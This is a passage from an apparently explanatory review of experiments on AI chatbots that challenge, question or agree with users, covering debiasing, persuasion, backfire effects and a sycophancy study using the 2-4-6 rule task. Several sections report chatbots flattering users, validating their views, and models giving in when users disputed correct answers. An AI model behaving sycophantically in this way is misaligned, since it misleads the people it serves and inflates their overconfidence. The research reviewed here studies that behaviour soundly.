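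The sunk-cost question is a slightly unfair test because its two versions also differ in what the club still owes. A volunteer who has paid only £30 can save £270 by moving, while one who has paid the full £300 saves nothing, so some of the gap between the versions may be sensible. But the library is the better room in both versions, and with compulsory advice fewer people kept the hotel in either. Among those who had paid £300, the share keeping it fell from 52.0% to 32.4%.

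The same check makes Pip's questions look worse than the table does. Among people who had paid £300, 53.1% kept the hotel after talking to the questioning version, slightly more than without AI. The gap narrowed because more of those who had paid only £30 kept it, 29.5% compared with 22.6% without AI. In the births question, the typical estimate after the low anchor fell from about 590 to about 300, further from the true figure of roughly 9,900. Reflection apparently gave people who didn't know the answer no information they could use to correct their estimates.

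The questions did clearly affect answers to the trolley problem. Without AI, approval of pulling the switch was 71 percentage points higher than approval of pushing the man. With Pip's questions, the gap was 56 points, mainly because approval of pushing rose from about 14% to 27%. In BIT's interpretation, the questions led people to notice how similar the two cases are and answer more consistently. That is plausible, but consistency is an improvement only if the cases are alike. BIT acknowledges that Kantian ethics treats them differently, because pushing the man uses him as a means to save the others.

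Uneven drop-out makes all these comparisons less certain. Of the people who started without AI, 94% finished, compared with 83% of those who could consult Pip, 70% of those who had to and 65% of those who got questions. Pip took up to ten seconds to reply, and the compulsory conversations lengthened the survey from about six minutes to nearly ten. The people who finished differed from those who left, for example in age and income. BIT calculated that some of the effects would shrink substantially or even reverse in the worst case, where the people who left were those whose answers would most weaken each result.

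### Whether a right answer debiases anyone

On the births question, people who had to consult Pip gave typical estimates of around 9,000 or 10,000, whichever anchor they had seen. A model that can supply the approximate number of births removes the need to resist the anchor, as a printed almanac would have. By Soll and colleagues' definition, most of this large improvement wouldn't count as debiasing.

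The hotel question is a better candidate, since it already contained all the facts people needed. Pip emphasised that the library was better no matter how much they had spent. That put the facts in a form people could use, so the decision, at least, was less biased.

The person making the decision may not have changed, however. BIT later removed access to Pip and asked everyone two similar questions. One asked them to choose a gym membership, with a decoy option shown to half the participants. The other asked how likely they were to see a film with terrible reviews, when they either had or hadn't bought a non-refundable ticket. The groups did not differ significantly on either question. Having just read sound advice about a hotel booking apparently did not help people ignore the price of a cinema ticket.

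This was a demanding test after a single conversation about each bias, and longer practice might have had a lasting effect. The bad advice about the decoy didn't carry over either. The result also doesn't show that thinking of one's own reasons teaches more, because BIT had no group that wrote out reasons without a chatbot.

Whether this matters depends on what people want from the advice. Someone who only needs to book a room can be content with a better decision, just as she can use a calculator without learning arithmetic. But she depends on the model being right about each new question, and the magazine subscriptions show that it may be wrong about a textbook bias. The woman with the job offer is worse off still, because no app can give her a figure like 11% for the share of people who regret taking such jobs.

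BIT's participants also got ordinary help from Pip rather than asking it to argue against them. A fair test of counterarguments needs ordinary help as one of its comparisons. That help succeeded on three of the questions, which suggests that asking a model directly may be enough when it can give the answer or the relevant principle.

### Questions that contain a point

The weak results for Pip's questions seem to conflict with a 2023 study by Danry and colleagues, which found that people became better at spotting flawed reasoning when an AI framed its explanations as questions. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) describes a model used in this way as more of a coach than a source of information.

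The two results may be compatible, because they involved different kinds of questions. An explanation rephrased as a question still contains its point. Suppose the woman says the founder isn't worried about money. A model could tell her that his confidence is weak evidence, or it could ask, "Would a founder who had failed to find investors tell you he was worried?" The question leaves the last step to her, but the model has already found the gap in her reasoning. Pip's suggested questions, such as "What would a successful outcome look like?", would fit almost any decision, so they leave the user to find the gap herself, which is the part people find hard.

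If this explanation is right, a reason prompted by a good question is partly supplied and partly self-generated. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) proposes another mixture, in which users first give their own rationale and the AI extends it, so that they don't have to interpret a separate opinion. For example, the woman could say that she expects to learn more in a small team, and the model could build on that by asking who would teach her.

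Leaving people more of the work isn't always better, though. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which people relied less on an AI's incorrect answers when it showed part of a solution than when it gave no explanation, and least when it showed the complete solution. Perhaps people find it easier to check a finished argument than to complete half of one. The paper also cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the task alone. A general objection to a job offer doesn't meet that condition, because checking whether a small company is risky takes about as much work as investigating it from scratch.

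### Arguing back

People who read an objection may also start thinking of their own reasons for the side they were already on. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments on this that he ran with Jung. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and was instructed to persuade each participant of the opposite view.

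People who thought they were talking to a person argued back more, and changed their minds less, than those who thought they were talking to an AI. They disagreed openly, used more words like "but" and "however", and gave more reasons for their own position. Tomaino explains that each "yes, but" strengthens a person's original view by making her think of another reason for it, which is the reverse of considering the opposite.

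People apparently held back because they thought arguing with an AI was pointless. In pilot studies, they rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many said that its position was fixed or that it couldn't really hold an opinion. Participants argued more, and the AI's advantage shrank, when the researchers told them that the AI could change its mind or gave them an explicit goal of persuading their partner. The advantage disappeared when participants got a message they couldn't answer. This fits the experiment Hedrih describes, in which an AI label didn't change the effect of written policy messages.

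However, PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes research in which talking to an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognised that it was an AI. The subject may explain the difference. People who want to defend a conspiracy theory may argue with anyone, and specific evidence against it could matter more than who presents it. Another possibility is that Tomaino's effect is limited to low-stakes topics like exercise.

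Arguing less with a chatbot may help someone worried about confirmation bias, because she is less likely to answer every objection by defending her plan, but it may also keep her from discovering that an objection is bad. Tomaino's model argued for the opposite of whatever people believed, on questions without a right answer, so its greater influence wasn't evidence of better judgement. On a question with a right answer, someone who started out right would also have argued less and been more likely to end up wrong.

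People are also often wrong to believe that an AI won't change its position. In the sycophancy tests, many models gave in when users disputed their answers. As people discover this, they may start arguing with chatbots as they do with each other, and the difference Tomaino found could fade.

A chatbot's challenge can also make people put more effort into the conversation. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, summarises an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot challenged them wrote longer replies, developed their thoughts more and felt they had learned more than those whose chatbot validated them. A popular chatbot without special instructions had about the same effect as the validating one. Hall and Hart take the longer replies as a sign of more active thinking. But some of that thinking may have been self-defence,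 since the length of a reply doesn't show whether a person is reconsidering or building a better case for what she already wanted to do.

### Deciding before reading

Another way to keep people thinking is to make them decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 as one of several "cognitive forcing" techniques, which interrupt the habit of accepting recommendations automatically. *AI Watchdog* reports that such techniques reduced people's deference to AI more reliably than explanations did, at least in one-off decisions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that the stricter versions led to better decisions but were less pleasant to use.

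Later results are less consistent. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing techniques failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. If this holds more widely, such techniques may help least the people who are most inclined to let the AI decide.

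It also matters whether people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Both versions of Hansen and Lind's chatbot told users to review the patient's data before asking for a prediction. Nine of the ten students said the prediction had made them rethink, but six of those nine admitted that they hadn't formed a view beforehand. One said he had "trusted it blindly". The predictions came from a conventional statistical model that was right only 61% of the time. The students had no medical training and little reason to trust their own judgment, but their answers show that telling people to look first doesn't guarantee that they'll form their own opinion.

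Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested whether the order of thinking and consulting an AI matters on a longer task. Their 393 participants imagined they were on a city council. A company had contaminated the water supply and was offering to deal with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents of varying reliability, some for the offer and some against, and wrote an essay defending a decision. They had 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

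People who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays when they had 10 minutes, but when they had 30 minutes, those who began on their own tended to do better, whether or not they got the chatbot later. People who had it from the start also remembered less of the documents than people who never had it. All the groups rated their own critical thinking about the same, so they probably wouldn't have noticed the difference.

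Zhi and colleagues also measured how one-sided the essays were by taking the difference between the number of valid arguments for the offer and the number against, so an essay with four for and one against would score 3. Among people given 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot for the last ten wrote less one-sided essays than those who had no AI, and made about as many arguments overall.

This is encouraging for anyone who thinks first and then asks what she has missed. But participants could ask the chatbot anything, so we can't attribute the result to counterarguments specifically. Balanced answers also score as less biased even where the evidence favours one side. A council member who found four good arguments against the offer and one for it would score as more biased than a colleague who stopped after one argument on each side.

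An experiment on fact-checking notes for social media tested something closer to the advice. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) had people write a note, get feedback from an AI and then revise it. The AI argued against some notes, supported others and rephrased the rest, and a second group of participants judged the notes' quality. The writers had committed to a position before the AI opposed it, but the AI didn't ask any of them to come up with their own objections.

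Comparisons between reasons people think of themselves and reasons supplied by an AI are hard to find in the chatbot experiments of 2025 and 2026. In a simple version, everyone would answer the same questions, then one group would write two objections to their own answers while another read two from a model, and everyone would reconsider. If the readers improved more, the model's objections might just have been better. A third group could read the objections that people in the first group had written against the same answers. The first and third groups would then have identical reasons, so any difference between them would come from having to think of the reasons.

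## What happens to opinions when an AI argues back

Experiments on subjects like gun control or defence spending can show whether an AI's objections affect people's views and whether people resent the objections. Researchers record how far opinions move, how certain people feel and what they think of the chatbot. But these subjects have no agreed correct answers to measure opinions against, and a softer opinion isn't necessarily more accurate, so the experiments can't show that anyone became less biased.

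### Agreeable, disagreeable and ordinary chatbots

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these projects, with three experiments and 3,285 participants. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it, talked briefly with GPT-4o, and gave both ratings again. One group's chatbot had instructions to affirm the person's views, and another's had instructions to question them and open the person up to other perspectives. A third group discussed gun control with GPT-4o as it normally behaves, and the control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs.

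The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 and 1,019 people, on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. It left out the ordinary chatbot and split the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots into versions that supplied facts and versions that did not.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the agreeable chatbot raised attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while the disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. Rathje and colleagues report that the disagreeable chatbot also lowered certainty.

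Without a control group, agreement alone can create the gap between agreeable and disagreeable chatbots. The main results of the third experiment compare the two directly, so they are weak evidence on whether disagreement softened anyone's view. The 2.28-point fall is better evidence that it did, but it is small. Everyone may have moved slightly, or one person in ten may have moved about 23 points while the rest stayed where they were.

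Atamer, Pinto and colleagues (2026) found a sharper asymmetry among 482 adults. People became more confident when an AI agreed with them, but they did not become significantly less confident when it disagreed, and they viewed the AI less favorably when it did. This doesn't necessarily contradict the larger project, since an experiment of that size could easily miss a two-point effect.

In the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot ended up with more extreme views than those who had talked to the disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. Validation made the conversations more enjoyable, but the one-sided choice of facts had the main effect on opinions.

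A chatbot that merely disagrees, without giving facts, may not do much for someone who wants her opinion tested, and the generic objections that models tend to write may have the same problem. But the facts a chatbot gives when it argues against her are selected to support one side. Someone who starts with a sensible view of gun control could hear five true facts against it and end up with a worse view.

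The ordinary chatbot had no significant effect on how extreme people's opinions were, although the researchers had expected it to make them more extreme, as the agreeable one did. Human Progress quotes the abstract of another experiment, with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences. On average, an AI's advice moved people away from their initial leanings, even though the model flattered them and mostly offered considerations on their side. Most of the experts surveyed beforehand had predicted the opposite.

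One possible explanation is that a slanted answer can still be less slanted than a person's own thinking. Someone who has thought of five reasons for a policy and none against it will encounter two new objections in a reply that gives four reasons for and two against. An ordinary conversation may therefore provide some of the benefit people hope to get from asking for counterarguments.

### How many people change their position

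A smaller experiment seems to show a much larger effect. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 students discussed with chatbots whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. All the chatbots ran on GPT-3.5, which was well behind the leading models by the time the results appeared. After each of the student's arguments, the opposing chatbot disagreed and gave a reason, the reinforcing chatbot agreed and gave a reason, and the balanced chatbot gave one argument on each side. The conversations lasted five to ten rounds.

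Each student then discussed the same question with a person who worked for the researchers and followed a script. This person disagreed at first and gradually worked towards a consensus. The last column of the table shows how often the students' replies in that conversation expressed agreement.

| Chatbot | Students | Changed position after the chatbot | Agreed with the person |
|---|---|---|---|
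| Opposing | 27 | 16 (59%) | 31% of replies |
| Balanced | 29 | 9 (31%) | 39% of replies |
| Reinforcing | 27 | 9 (33%) | 49% of replies |

The 59% figure overstates the effect of opposition, because a third of the students whose chatbot agreed with everything they said also changed position. Many of them evidently had no settled view. Moving from "agree" to "not sure" also counted as a change. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can show only that opposition produced a rate of change roughly 26 to 28 percentage points higher than agreement did.

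Even that is uncertain with so few people. The difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant, with a chi-square value of 4.51 against the usual threshold of 3.84. The paper reports the difference between the opposing and reinforcing chatbots as non-significant in its text but significant in its summary table. The same test on the numbers above gives about 3.65, just below the threshold.

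The result is also hard to compare with the one on gun control, because the two projects measured different things. Suppose support for a policy is scored from 0 to 100, with anything above 50 counted as agreement. Someone who goes from 52 to 48 changes sides by moving only four points, while someone who goes from 95 to 60 moves 35 points and still supports the policy. If many of the students started near the middle, a modest push could have led many of them to change sides.

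Students trusted the opposing chatbot the least of the three, although they often described its reasoning as strong and said it had made them reconsider. This makes sense because Song and colleagues measured trust by asking whether the chatbot seemed impartial and free of a hidden agenda, as well as whether its advice was credible. Students could notice that a chatbot that disagreed with everything was not impartial and still find one of its points convincing. The reinforcing chatbot was just as partial, but students trusted it about as much as the balanced one.

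The students who had practised with the opposing chatbot agreed less with the person they talked to next, but they did not openly disagree more often. They also commented more on that person's reasoning, whereas students from the reinforcing group commented more on friendliness. So there was little sign that the opposing chatbot had made them combative.

### Strong convictions and the risk of backfire

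Most people don't feel strongly about whether growth helps the environment. Counterarguments cause the most concern when they challenge views people care about, because they might leave people holding those views more strongly than before. Psychologists call this a backfire effect.

Standard experiments are poorly suited to testing how people respond to arguments about the issues they care about most. If everyone reads about gun control, most participants will care more about another issue. In experiments published in the *American Political Science Review* in 2024, political scientists avoided this problem by asking people to describe the political issue that mattered most to them and their position on it. GPT-3, an early model, then wrote arguments tailored to each answer. The five most common issues, including abortion and immigration, made up just under half of the answers, and the rest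 covered dozens of others, from veterans' affairs to police reform.

In the first experiment, about 1,800 people wrote down their thoughts about the arguments they had read. Those who had read arguments for their own position dismissed or rejected them in about 9% of their comments, compared with about 25% among those who had read only opposing arguments.

The second experiment compared people's most important issue with one they cared less about. On the important issue, they rated arguments for their own side 2.69 points stronger than opposing ones, on a scale from 1 to 7. On the other issue, the gap was about half a point. People also rejected more of the opposing arguments when the issue was important to them. The researchers found no sign of opinions becoming more extreme, even though these conditions should produce a backfire effect.

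The researchers found little sign of persuasion either. Attitudes on the important issue did not shift significantly, although people's certainty did. Weak arguments don't obviously explain this, because 200 other people who compared GPT-3's arguments with highly rated ones from a human debating website preferred GPT-3's opposing arguments half the time. In a third experiment, longer and more emotional arguments shifted the strength of people's attitudes by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers treat this as evidence that GPT-3 could persuade, and note that the shift is about as large as effects in other research on political persuasion.

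On the less important issue, the effect of opposing arguments depended on whether a prompt had told people to be accurate or encouraged them to defend their side. With the accuracy prompt, people who read opposing arguments were 0.52 points less certain, on a nine-point scale, than people who read supporting ones. People who read a mixture of both were 0.39 points less certain than those who read only supporting arguments. With the other prompt, there was practically no difference between people who read opposing arguments and people who read supporting ones. Part of the gap under the accuracy prompt may come from supporting arguments making people more certain.

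Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reported a backfire effect in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*. In July and September 2024, 336 Americans rated their preferred level of defence spending from 1 to 8, exchanged at least six messages with a chatbot based on GPT-4-turbo, and then rated it again. One version of the chatbot argued for lower spending, another for higher spending, and a third was neutral, for comparison. All three had the same accurate facts, but the two that took sides framed them in terms of different values, such as pacifism or economic conservatism.

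On average, people moved in the direction their chatbot argued for, compared with the neutral group. But about a third of conservatives hardened their positions against the chatbot that argued for lower spending, as did over half of liberals against the one that argued for higher spending. Wise and colleagues suggest that this backfire may be more common when an AI appeals to values someone rejects than when it corrects a factual mistake.

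A backfire effect is possible, but the figures don't establish one. Some people give a different answer the second time whatever happens in between. Suppose 25 out of 100 conservatives would ask for higher spending after talking to a neutral chatbot, and 33 do so after talking to the one that argues for cuts. That chatbot then accounts for only eight of the 33. To find a backfire effect, researchers have to compare conservatives who talked to that chatbot with conservatives who talked to the neutral one, and splitting 336 people by both politics and chatbot leaves small groups.

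Wise and colleagues also excluded 178 of their 514 participants because they had connection problems, sent too few messages or did not finish the survey. Anyone who left because the chatbot irritated them would be missing from the results, so the experiment could just as easily understate resentment as overstate backfire.

The finding about values may still be useful to someone asking for counterarguments. A pacifist who asks for the case for a larger army might quickly dismiss an essay about national greatness. An argument that a weak army invites invasion, and so more deaths, appeals to something she already cares about. She is more likely to consider it seriously, though that appeal doesn't make it true.

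### Resentment and politeness

People may reject an objection because of how a chatbot phrases it. In psychology, reactance is the irritation people feel when something threatens their freedom to choose, and it can make them want the forbidden option more. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) tested this in *Polite But Boring?* with 158 people who imagined they were about to do something inadvisable, such as order a large pizza or water the garden with a hose. A chatbot then tried to change their minds.

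The direct version issued instructions, such as "You should not buy a new larger television." The polite version might ask whether the person had considered a lighter meal instead. A third version began a disapproving remark, appeared to catch itself, and finished more tactfully. The direct style caused the most reactance and changed people's intentions the least. The polite style caused less anger and was generally the most persuasive, but people found it dull. The third version also annoyed people, but it surprised and amused them too.

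Rudeness probably doesn't explain all of the direct chatbot's failure. The chatbot told people what to do without saying why, whereas at least some of the polite messages gave a reason, such as that a different meal would be healthier. A blunt objection with a reason might do much better. The participants were also only pretending to want the pizza, so refusing the advice had no real consequences for them.

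Politeness can make disagreement harder to notice. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) examined chatbots that presented themselves as supporters of the participant's own party or the other one, and that agreed or disagreed with the participant. Most people recognised which side the chatbot had taken, but they were worse at recognising disagreement than agreement, particularly from a chatbot on their own side. The paper suggests that the respectful tone may have made the disagreement seem less like opposition.

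So a very tactful reply may leave a reader believing that the chatbot broadly supports her. She would find the mistake hard to notice, because she would remember asking for objections and getting a reply. The main results of that experiment held among people who had clearly recognised the chatbot's position, so the misunderstanding did not explain them.

Participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues took disagreement as a sign of bias. They considered the disagreeable chatbots highly biased and the agreeable ones unbiased, although the researchers had instructed both to take a side. People who judge a chatbot's fairness by whether it agrees with them will correct for its slant only when it goes against their own views.

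People prefer agreeable chatbots. Participants in those experiments enjoyed talking to them more than to disagreeable ones and chose them when they could. The agreeable chatbots also inflated people's belief that they were better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. Lee reports that in Hall and Hart's experiment on relationship problems, people with the validating chatbot liked it better and were more inclined to use it again. Cheng and colleagues found a similar preference for affirmation.

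This preference for friendlier chatbots limits what counterarguments can achieve outside an experiment. A chatbot that reliably made people reconsider would help few of them if most switched to a friendlier one the next day. An experiment that assigns people to a disagreeable chatbot for ten minutes measures how it affects them while they use it, but provides little evidence of how many would choose to keep using it.

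### Choosing one's own opponents

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Experience*, gave people some of this choice with a system in which GPT-4 generates several characters, each with a profession and a background, who debate a question in turn. Users can edit, replace or delete the characters. An early version of the paper reported that these debates reduced confirmation bias compared with a search system. The researchers later reanalysed the experiment, and the 2025 version no longer supports that conclusion, although the claim remains in the title.

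Forty students took part, and 39 produced usable recordings. Each student explored four questions with each of the two systems, such as whether humans should colonise space or schools should ban TikTok. The comparison system searched the web and displayed passages for and against side by side. An eye tracker recorded what the students looked at, and the students rated their opinion on a five-point scale before and after each question.

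In the reanalysis, the students spent 54% of their viewing time on opposing material with the search system and 52% with the debates, adjusted for the number of characters on each side. With both systems, their opinions moved slightly away from where they had started. The average score, which combines the size of the change with the person's confidence, was 0.47 for search and 0.40 for the debates, and the median was zero for both. Neither difference between the systems was statistically significant.

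Two choices in this analysis should have favoured the debates, which makes their failure to outperform search more convincing. First, the adjustment gives a score of 50% to someone who picks two characters who agree with her and one who doesn't, and listens to each for a minute, even though she spends only a third of her time on the opposing side. Second, the researchers excluded cases in which a person had looked at only one side. Most of these were people who had used the debate system and picked only characters who agreed with them, so the analysis left out the debate system's worst failures.

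Part of the earlier, more favourable result may have come from how one measures a change of opinion. The change in ratings differed significantly between the two systems when the researchers subtracted the first rating from the second, but the difference disappeared when they measured movement away from a person's initial view. The two calculations can give different results. If equal numbers of supporters and opponents of colonising space all become one point more favourable, the average rating rises by one point. But the supporters have moved further towards their own side and the opponents away from theirs, so the average movement away from people's initial views is zero.

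Shi and colleagues still report one benefit, which they call a buffering effect. With the search system, people who scored higher on a questionnaire about confirmation bias paid less attention to opposing views. In the debates, this link was much weaker. But this difference between the systems was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.085 for viewing time and p = 0.15 for the number of times people's eyes settled on the text).

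The fitted model also suggests a less favorable interpretation. The table shows the share of viewing time the model predicts for opposing material. These predictions assume that the researchers coded the questionnaire's three levels as 1, 2 and 3, which is consistent with the averages they report.

| Tendency towards confirmation bias | Search system | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 58% | 52% |
| Medium | 54% | 52% |
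| High | 51% | 52% |

The debates barely changed the behaviour of the people most prone to bias. The gap between the groups closed mostly because the more open-minded people looked at opposing material less than they had with the search system.

Viewing time is an imperfect measure. Edwards and Smith found that people linger on arguments they want to refute, so a long look at an opposing passage may reflect either openness or hostility. Shi and colleagues add that the debates were shorter and easier to read, which could have reduced viewing time without reducing interest.

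Participants could choose their characters, and many said in interviews that they had tried to hear both sides. One described picking equal numbers of supporters and opponents. But according to the records, participants chose on average almost one fewer opposing character than supporting ones. Those who chose more opponents also changed their opinions more. The opponents may have persuaded them, or people who are willing to change their minds may also be more willing to invite opponents.

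### Asked-for and unasked-for opposition

The results of these experiments are roughly consistent, allowing for differences in design. Opposition from an AI moved many students on a question they had weak views about, moved people slightly on gun control, and did little on the issues they cared about most. It rarely seems to have moved people further from the AI's position. The length of the conversation may also matter, since reading four short arguments is less demanding than defending a view for ten rounds, but no experiment here varied length alone.

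But almost everyone who faced an opposing chatbot was assigned to one by a researcher. The woman with the job offer chose to ask for the case against taking it, and several differences between her situation and theirs could make the objections more or less effective.

Someone who asks for counterarguments has less reason to resent them than someone who gets them uninvited, which can feel like an attempt to take a decision away from her. She may also read them in a different frame of mind. In the experiments with GPT-3, opposing arguments lowered certainty on less important issues among people prompted to be accurate, but not among those prompted to defend their side. Someone who sincerely asks for counterarguments has in effect prompted herself to be accurate, though someone who asks so that she can say she considered both sides may be closer to the people defending their side.

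A requested objection gives a user less information than a warning the model adds when she asks a neutral question, because such a warning suggests that something in her description looked wrong. She may therefore be justified in discounting the fact that the model objected, but not the objections themselves. The danger is that she dismisses both, thinking the model objected only because she asked.

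Asking also lets her control how hard the challenge is. She can request "a few possible downsides" or the strongest case an experienced critic could make, and she can stop reading whenever she likes. Participants in the debate experiment had similar control and used it to invite fewer opponents, while people assigned to a disagreeable chatbot could not make it agreeable.

If the people who ask an AI for counterarguments are mostly those already open to changing their minds, they may respond to them better than the average participant but also need them less. The people who most need a challenge may never ask for one, and the experiments suggest that they would think the chatbot biased if it challenged them anyway.

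Researchers could separate these possibilities by first asking everyone whether they want a chatbot to argue against them, then assigning people at random regardless of the answer. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people say yes. Half of them get the opposing chatbot and half get an ordinary one, and the 700 who said no are split the same way. The difference between the two halves of the 300 shows what opposition does for people who want it, which is the effect the usual advice depends on. Comparing it with the difference among the 700 shows whether imposed opposition works as well. The main complication is that some of the 300 would be disappointed not to get the chatbot they asked for, so it would be better to tell people only that their preference might not be met.

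## What AI opposition does to judgements and choices

A number puzzle, unlike a question about gun control, has an agreed right answer, so researchers can see whether a challenge from an AI brings people closer to it. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, gave 557 people a version of Wason's 2-4-6 task in which GPT-5.1 supplied the further triplets instead of the participants. The hidden rule was that all three numbers are even.

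### Learning a rule from a chatbot's examples

The task had three rounds. In each one, participants saw a sequence, wrote down what they thought the rule was, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. Everyone saw 2-4-6 first, so they had only two more sequences to learn from before their final guess. Five groups each had a chatbot with different instructions.

| Chatbot | How it chose examples | Found the rule |
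|---|---|---|
| Random | From a prepared list of random even numbers, whatever the person's guess | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | To fit the rule but break the person's guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instructions about examples, but told to validate the person enthusiastically | 11.8% |
| Confirming | To fit both the rule and the person's guess | 8.4% |
| Default | No instructions beyond running the task | 5.9% |

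Five times as many people found the rule with random examples as with the default chatbot, a difference of 23.6 percentage points that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that the disconfirming chatbot helped is much weaker. Its lead of 8.2 points over the default was significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.043), and the 95% confidence interval just reached zero. Its lead of 5.7 points over the confirming chatbot was not significant, and neither was the difference between the confirming and default chatbots. Batista and Griffiths don't report a test comparing random with disconfirming examples, but with about 100 people in each group, the gap of 15 points is more than two standard errors, so it is probably real.

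Confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and 5.4 with the default one, even though more than nine in ten people in both groups finished with the wrong rule. Confidence fell by 20.6 points with disconfirming examples and by 56.8 with random ones. Every difference in confidence that Batista and Griffiths tested was significant except the one between the confirming and default chatbots.

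Most people in the disconfirming group were wrong, so becoming less sure was an improvement for them. But confidence seems to have fallen more among those who were right. Those who failed to find the rule lost 15.8 points on average, which implies that those who found it lost roughly 50. Perhaps they had seen two guesses fail and no longer trusted the third, which was correct.

In the random group, 16.1% of people left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. The people who left may have been the most confused, which could have made random examples look more helpful than they were, but not by enough to change how the groups ranked. If a similar share left without making a final guess, and all of them would have failed, about 25% of the random group would still have found the rule.

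### Why matching examples mislead even a careful reasoner

Batista and Griffiths argue that people don't need to have any confirmation bias to be misled in this way. They consider a person who updates her beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule, but who assumes that the chatbot picks its examples without regard to her guess. If *h* is a possible rule and *d* is an example, her new belief in *h* is proportional to

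P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*).

An unbiased source draws each example *d* from the true rule, so over many examples the user's belief settles on the rule that best predicts what the world produces. A sycophantic chatbot draws *d* from the rule she has just named, and she mistakes examples based on her own guess for evidence about the true rule.

Suppose 100 such people have seen 2-4-6. Each gives an 80% chance to "even numbers going up by two" and a 20% chance to "any even numbers", which is the correct rule. Each person names one rule to the chatbot. The split matches their beliefs, so 80 name the narrow rule and 20 name the broad one. Assume for simplicity that one in ten random even sequences goes up by two.

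The 80 who named the narrow rule all see a sequence like 8-10-12. By chance, so do two of the 20 who named the broad rule. These 82 people raise their belief in the narrow rule to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), or about 98%. The other 18 see a sequence that doesn't go up by two, and drop the narrow rule. The average belief in the narrow rule is 82 × 0.98 / 100, which is still 80%, so on average the group is no closer to the true rule, and 82 people are more confident in the wrong one. If the chatbot had drawn its examples from the true rule for everyone, 90 of the 100 would have dropped the narrow rule after one example, and 99 after two.

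The argument depends on people not knowing how the chatbot chooses sequences. If someone knew that it would show her a matching sequence whatever the rule was, she would learn nothing from seeing one, and her confidence would not change.

### What 2-8-14 rules out

This seems to favor a chatbot that looks for examples against the user's guess, so it is surprising that the disconfirming chatbot had so little effect. One of Batista and Griffiths' examples suggests why. A participant guesses that the numbers go up by two, and the chatbot shows her 2-8-14. The table compares that sequence with two others that also fit the true rule.

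| Possible rule | 2-8-14 | 4-6-20 | 26-4-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers going up by two | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |
| Numbers going up in equal steps | possible | ruled out | ruled out |
| Even numbers in increasing order | possible | possible | ruled out |
| Any even numbers | possible | possible | possible |
| Any whole numbers | possible | possible | possible |

The sequence 2-8-14 rules out her guess but not the other four rules. Her natural next guess is that the numbers go up in equal steps. The chatbot might disprove that with 4-6-20, and she might conclude that the rule is even numbers in increasing order. That was her last round, and Batista and Griffiths counted this answer as wrong because it is too specific. She still has the wrong rule after the chatbot has disproved two of her guesses.

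A sequence such as 26-4-18 would have ruled out all three of her guesses. A random list will contain many like it, because most sequences of random even numbers are neither evenly spaced nor in order. None of the sequences can rule out "any whole numbers", since they all contain only even numbers. To doubt that rule, she has to notice that nine even numbers in a row would be a coincidence, with a 1 in 512 chance of happening if odd and even numbers were equally likely.

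The disconfirming chatbot only had to contradict the person's current guess, and it could do that with an example very similar to the ones they expected. The smaller fall in confidence in this group fits that explanation. A better opponent could have chosen 26-4-18 on purpose, so the result doesn't show that opposition always teaches people less than random examples do. But it suggests that telling a model to contradict someone isn't enough to get it to provide the examples they most need.

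### Objections and rates

Evidence selected to oppose a view has a further weakness, which applies outside puzzles. If the woman with the job offer asks for stories of people who regretted leaving a steady job for a small company, a chatbot could find three whether 5% or 50% of such people had regrets, so she would learn almost nothing from them about her own chances. She would learn more from ten people who had made the same move, chosen without regard to how it went. If three of them had regrets, she would have a rough estimate, and she would also hear from the seven who didn't.

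The three stories may still help by showing her how such moves go wrong. A search for counterexamples is also better than a random sample when a single exception would disprove a claim. Suppose the founder says that the company has never paid its staff late, but it did so in one month out of 60. If she checks three months at random, she has a 95% chance of missing it, whereas someone looking for a late payment would go straight to it. But she mostly wants to know how likely something is, and for that she should ask what usually happens.

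### Thirty decisions and two leanings

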